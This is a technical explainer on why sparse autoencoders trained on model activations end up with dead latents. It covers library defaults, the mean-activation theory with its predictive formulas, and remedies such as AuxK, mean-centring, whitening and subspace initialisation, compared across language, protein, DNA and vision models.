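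SAELens removed ghost gradients in version 6, whose undated migration guide lists them among rarely used and legacy options that confused new users. The guide does not list resampling. Version 6 also made parts of Anthropic's April recipe compulsory: the decoder always starts with the April method, the L1 penalty accounts for decoder length, and $b_d$ starts at zero. The guide's example for a standard ReLU SAE also uses the April values of 5 for the L1 coefficient and 0.00005 for the learning rate. But the example still subtracts $b_d$ from the input, which the April recipe had stopped doing.

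For JumpReLU, SAELens version 6 raised the default window width from 0.001 to 0.05 and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01, to make the SAEs respond faster during training. The library has since added support for Anthropic's January 2025 method.

The dictionary_learning library, which accompanied an early set of open SAEs trained mostly by the 2023 recipe, also gained ghost gradients when an outside contributor added them. Like SAELens, it later offered Google DeepMind's JumpReLU. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners preferred BatchTopK because it was much easier to train. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number on each token.

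EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built its sparsify library around TopK from the start, roughly following Gao and colleagues. One of its developers reported success against dead latents with the optimisers Muon and Signum instead of Adam, and with a schedule that gradually lowers $k$ during training. Makhzani and Frey used essentially the same schedule in 2013.

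## 2025 to 2026: why some models still produce mostly dead latents

Researchers working on language models developed most of the treatments so far. Simon and colleagues trained the same TopK SAE, with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, on models of text, images, proteins and DNA. On GPT-2 almost no latents were dead. On AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind, 72% were dead, even with AuxK. In ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

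The training setup was the same each time, so the cause had to be in the activations. In the layers with many dead latents, a few neurons had large values that hardly changed from token to token. Most of the latents were dead before the first training step, although Simon's team had expected such neurons to damage training gradually.

### How the average activation silences latents

At the start of training the biases are zero, so a latent's pre-activation is just $w_i \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector, this splits into two parts:

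$$z_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The shift, $w_i\cdot\mu$, is the same for every input. The signal, $w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$, depends on the input.

Suppose the activations in the two-neuron example average (10, 0), and each neuron varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Latent A, with encoder vector (1, 0), has a shift of +10 and fires on nearly every input. Latent C, with (−0.6, 0.8), has a shift of −6, and since its signal has a standard deviation of only 1, it almost never fires. Only latent B, with (0, 1), has no shift, so whether it fires depends on what the input contains.

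Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each neuron. In the example, $\gamma$ is $10/\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.

### Predicting the share of dead latents

The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{n}$ across latents, while a typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$ across inputs.

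A latent with a negative shift survives if at least one input has a signal large enough to lift it above zero. Among $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations above the average, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A latent is dead by ReLU if its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $n$ and gives

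$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly the same $k$ latents win on every input, namely those with the largest shifts. The bar is then almost constant, at $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/m)$ standard deviations of the shifts, where $m$ is the number of latents. For 64 of 8,192 latents, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the share that never clears the bar is

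$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, $C/\gamma$ is 0.284. The formulas give $\Phi(-0.284)$, or 39%, as the share of latents that never rise above zero, and $\Phi(2.13)$, or 98%, as the share that never reach the top 64. The 98% includes the 39%, because a latent must rise above zero to reach the top 64.

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
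|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

With ReLU, the share of dead latents cannot pass 50%, because about half of all random encoder vectors point towards the average activation. With TopK, the share can reach $1 - k/m$, here 99.2%.

The share of latents that die this way depends little on how many inputs researchers check. Checking 10 million inputs instead of 100,000 raises $C$ to 5.2 and lowers the ReLU share at $\gamma = 15$ only from 39% to 36%. The ReLU formula also doesn't include the dictionary size, so a large average activation can't explain why the dead share in Anthropic's three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, which all used the same layer, rose from 2% to 65% as the dictionary grew.

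### How well the prediction holds

On synthetic data, the share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$ and stayed close to the formulas' predictions, though the TopK formula became accurate only above $\gamma = 3$. Simon and colleagues then compared $\gamma$ with the share of latents dead at initialisation in 454 combinations of model and layer from 19 models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents dead by ReLU and 0.89 for latents dead by TopK, with nothing fitted to the data.

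They normalised each token's activations before measuring $\gamma$, which matters a great deal for some models. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, the correlation without normalisation was −0.61, the opposite of what they expected. Their reason for normalising doesn't depend on this result. Doubling the length of a token's activation vector doubles all its pre-activations, so the same latents are selected, but a few tokens with very long vectors can inflate $\sigma$ and hide a large average.

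The ReLU formula overestimates how many latents are dead in some layers, by 5 to 15% in several layers of ESM3, because it assumes a normally distributed signal. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signals reach about 8 standard deviations instead of the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution, which is enough to activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

The correlations concern untrained SAEs. They do not show how many latents will be dead at the end of a run, because some revive.

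### Why training takes so long to fix it

The pre-encoder bias $b_d$ could solve the problem by learning the average activation. On synthetic data with $\gamma$ at 5 or below, it learned 99% of the average within about 200,000 steps. At $\gamma = 20$, it had learned about 90% after 2 million steps. At $\gamma = 30$ and above, it had learned only 50 to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead.

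Latents that were dead only because they did not make the top $k$ came back much sooner, within about 200,000 steps at $\gamma = 20$, even when Simon and colleagues froze the bias. The live latents first learn to reconstruct the average, which takes large activations. Later their activations shrink, so the threshold for the top $k$ falls and other latents exceed it.

The bias learns slowly for two reasons. First, on a neuron with a value of 1,000, changing an encoder weight by 0.001 moves the pre-activation by 1, while changing the bias by 0.001 moves it by less than 0.001. Second, this lets the live latents capture the average long before the bias does, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. The bias reached 99% of the average in about 120,000 steps with all the weights frozen, but only about 87% after a million steps of normal training.

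Recovery time therefore depends on the absolute length of $\mu$ as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both start with about 98% of latents dead. But the average activation has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. (The final figures for AlphaFold3 differ between experiments, so the contrast with GPT-2 is more reliable than any one percentage.)

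Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. At 0.001, the highest rate that Simon's team tried on real activations, 100,000 steps can move an entry of the bias by about 100. After that many steps on AlphaFold3 and two other models with high $\gamma$, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance it had to travel.

### What AuxK can and cannot revive

The version of AuxK that Simon and colleagues tested applies a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations, so a latent whose pre-activations are all negative gets no gradient from it. Removing the ReLU might not help much, because AuxK picks the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. At $\gamma = 15$, about 4,800 of the 8,192 latents are dead even though their pre-activations are sometimes positive, and AuxK would mostly pick those.

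AuxK still reduced the number of latents dead by ReLU because it prevented new deaths. As the live latents' activations shrink, the threshold for entering the top $k$ falls, and some of these latents drop below zero. Without AuxK, at $\gamma = 20$, one latent died this way for every two that came back into the top $k$, and at 30 or above, about as many died as came back. AuxK prevented nearly all of these deaths up to $\gamma = 20$, but not at 30. It did not make the bias learn faster.

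This explains why AuxK's results vary so much. In the middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, AuxK cut the share of latents that were dead at the end of training from about 75% to about 25%. On the worst models in the comparison, more than 75% of latents stayed dead even with AuxK. It worked far better in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval that used SAEs with 9,216 latents on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) from a Gemini model. There, AuxK reduced the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 at $k = 64$, and from 1,296 to 184 at $k = 128$.

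Simon and colleagues also tried ghost gradients on ReLU SAEs. These helped somewhat with latents that died during training but not with latents silenced by the average activation. The researchers suspect that the exponential of a very negative pre-activation is too small to give a useful gradient. The scaling step in Anthropic's original procedure would correct for these small values only if all the dead latents were equally far below zero.

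### Mean-centring

The remedy is to initialize the bias $b_d$ to $\mu$. This removes the shift, so every latent responds to differences between inputs. The only added computation is one estimate of $\mu$ from a sample of the data.

Simon and colleagues mostly centred activations on the geometric median of 500 tokens instead of the arithmetic mean. The choice made little difference on 15 of their 19 models, but on the other four, a few tokens with extremely large activations pulled the arithmetic mean away from the typical token. In layer 16 of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 89% with the arithmetic mean and none with the geometric median.

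Centring reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without an auxiliary loss. With centring, the share stayed near zero throughout training in the ESM3 layer where AuxK had left about 25% dead.

To test whether the extra live latents were useful, Simon's team took 187 biological concepts from the Swiss-Prot protein database and counted those that at least one latent could predict with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

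| Latents | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

With centring, an SAE with 2,048 latents captured more concepts than one four times its size without centring. These counts come from one layer of one model at $k = 16$, and the baseline did not use AuxK, which would have made it harder to beat.

Fewer dead latents do not always mean a better SAE. In the same layer, rescaling each token's activations to a standard size reduced the dead share to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than the untreated baseline. Centring does not make every latent meaningful either. Almost no latents were dead in the centred ESM3 SAE, but around 3,000 of its 8,192 latents scored zero on a measure of how similar a latent's strongest inputs are to one another. Roughly 5,000 scored above zero, compared with about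 1,500 in the baseline.

Centring also helped JumpReLU SAEs. The share of dead latents fell from 62.8% to zero on DINOv2-L, another vision model. It also fell to zero on AlphaFold3, but more than 640 latents fired on each input instead of the target of 64. In ReLU SAEs, a heavy L1 penalty could undo the benefit. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, a centred SAE had about 80% dead latents at the highest penalty.

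### Recipes that already centred the data

Earlier SAEs had also used centring. Bricken and colleagues initialised $b_d$ at the geometric median in 2023, and Joseph Bloom did the same for his GPT-2 SAEs. According to Simon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues also centred the data, but said only that it helps training and did not test it separately.

Anthropic dropped the step, along with the pre-encoder bias, in April 2024. The starting biases in its January 2025 recipe indirectly make up for the average. Omitting the step often matters little on language models, since Simon's team could train SAEs without dead latents on every one they tried.

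Their test of AuxK used a baseline that started with all biases at zero, whereas OpenAI's recipe combined AuxK with centring. The results show that AuxK cannot replace centring on a model like AlphaFold3, but they don't show how well OpenAI's full recipe would work there.

### When a few directions hold most of the variance

In Evo1, a model trained on DNA sequences, centring reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%, but about 58% were still dead after training. All the remaining dead latents were dead because TopK did not select them. In the Evo1 layer that Simon and colleagues used, 4 of the 4,096 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) account for 99% of the variance. Latents that line up with those four directions have much larger pre-activations than the others and take almost every place in the top 64.

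Whitening removes this advantage. It rotates the centred activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to the same variance. After whitening, no latents were dead at initialisation on any model in the comparison. Rescaling each neuron separately only reduced the share of dead latents on Evo1 to 49%, because it leaves the correlations between neurons in place.

Simon's team recommend whitening when the effective rank of the activations is below about 2% of the number of neurons. Effective rank estimates how many directions carry the variance. In their table, this rule flags too many models. At the layer where centring worked worst, eight models fall below 2%. After centring, 21 to 73% of latents were still dead in five of them, but 2.3% or less were in the other three.

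Whitening also changes what the SAE learns, because errors in low-variance directions now count as much as errors in high-variance ones. This may be a benefit. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) found that SAEs trained on whitened activations isolated known concepts better, although they reconstructed the activations less well.

### Low-rank attention outputs

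Language models have a milder version of the problem, in the outputs of their attention layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that these outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. (They calculate effective rank from singular values and Simon's team from variances, which gives lower numbers, so the percentages in the two papers are not comparable.)

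They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the 4,096-dimensional activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of dead latents.

| Activations | Effective rank | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
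| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs always have far more dead latents than the residual stream at the same layer. But the residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, and at $k = 32$, 45.7% of latents are dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, so something besides effective rank must matter. Wang and colleagues write that the causal mechanism is unresolved.

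One possible cause is a large average activation. Their SAEs have no pre-encoder bias and start with all biases at zero, so a large average could cause dead latents here too. They did not measure the average, and Simon's team did not train SAEs on attention outputs.

Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, starts every latent inside the part of the space that the data use. It takes the 768 directions with the most variance as the columns of a matrix $V$, removes everything else from each random decoder vector, and copies the result to the encoder:

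$$d_i \leftarrow V V^{\top} d_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow d_i$$

For attention outputs at layer 15 with $k = 50$, about 16,100 of the 32,768 latents were dead without treatment, compared with 55 with AuxK and 4 with the new initialisation. The normalised squared errors were 0.334, 0.322 and 0.317, respectively. The new initialisation's gain over AuxK is small but persisted in a test with 15 random seeds.

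AuxK left almost no dead latents here but failed on AlphaFold3. The difference would make sense if most of the latents here died by losing the competition, since AuxK can still train such latents, but Wang and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of death.

With a million latents, the new initialisation left more latents dead than AuxK did but reconstructed the activations better. AuxK had kept some latents alive that contributed little. To reduce the dead share from 87% to below 1% at this size, Wang's team also had to replace Adam with SparseAdam, which updates a weight and its running averages only when the weight has a gradient.

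One proposed cause is stale momentum, meaning that Adam's stored averages no longer suit a latent that has been silent for a long time. During the silence, both averages decay almost to zero. When the latent fires once, the average of squared gradients, which Adam divides by, is still tiny, so at Adam's usual settings the first step is about three times the learning rate. The average of past gradients then keeps the weight moving, and the steps add up to about 32 times the learning rate. A latent that rarely fires can therefore change a lot each time it does, and one bad change can silence it permanently.

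The initialisation made little difference on the residual stream of layer 15. It also hardly helped when training started with many latents firing and gradually reduced the number, as in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, because the latents drifted out of the active subspace before the SAE became sparse. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that it worked only with one or two directions instead of 768, which means the whole dictionary starts on a line or a plane.

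### Other explanations

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, blame the encoder's dot product, which grows with the length of the input as well as with how closely the input matches the latent. They argue that latents that respond to length take places in the top $k$, so latents for content are rarely selected, get no gradient and never develop. Their replacement score multiplies the cosine between the input and the encoder vector by the input's length raised to a learned power. A power of 1 would restore the dot product, but on the language model Qwen3-8B the power settled at about 0.26.

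The average activation alone doesn't easily explain some of their results. Even though they initialize $b_d$ at the geometric median, 77.4% of the standard encoder's latents were dead in one comparison, and 89.4% were dead with a dictionary three times as large. In their main runs, which used AuxK and 500 million tokens, neither encoder had dead latents, but the new score still raised the accuracy of the best single latent at identifying a known concept from 67% to 81%. This is better evidence that a dictionary can be used poorly even when its latents are live than that the dot product causes dead latents.

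The theory also fits BatchTopK better than TopK. In BatchTopK, inputs with long centred vectors can take places from inputs with short ones. In TopK, each input has its own $k$ places, and lengthening its centred vector multiplies all its dot products by the same factor. With TopK, the gain from the cosine score shrank to 5 to 7 percentage points.

One dominant direction does not necessarily cause dead latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle layer of GPT-2, yet Simon's team had almost no dead latents on that model. Much of that variance comes from extreme values on particular tokens, and on every other token the latents still compete on nearly equal terms. This is a good reason to normalise each token before measuring effective rank, as Simon's team did.

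Other researchers look for the cause in the training process. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes dead latents to spurious minima, poor solutions that gradient descent cannot leave in small steps. It reports that resampling dead latents helps SAEs escape these minima. The results in *SynthSAEBench* are consistent with this. Even with an auxiliary loss, BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents when only 15 latents fired per input. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of different sizes together, had even more, though adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested design reduced the number.

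*Aligned Training* (2026) restricts the weights that training can reach and reports almost no dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents had around 20% dead. The tests used the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, so they do not show whether the restriction would help on a model like AlphaFold3, where most SAE latents are dead before training can act on them.
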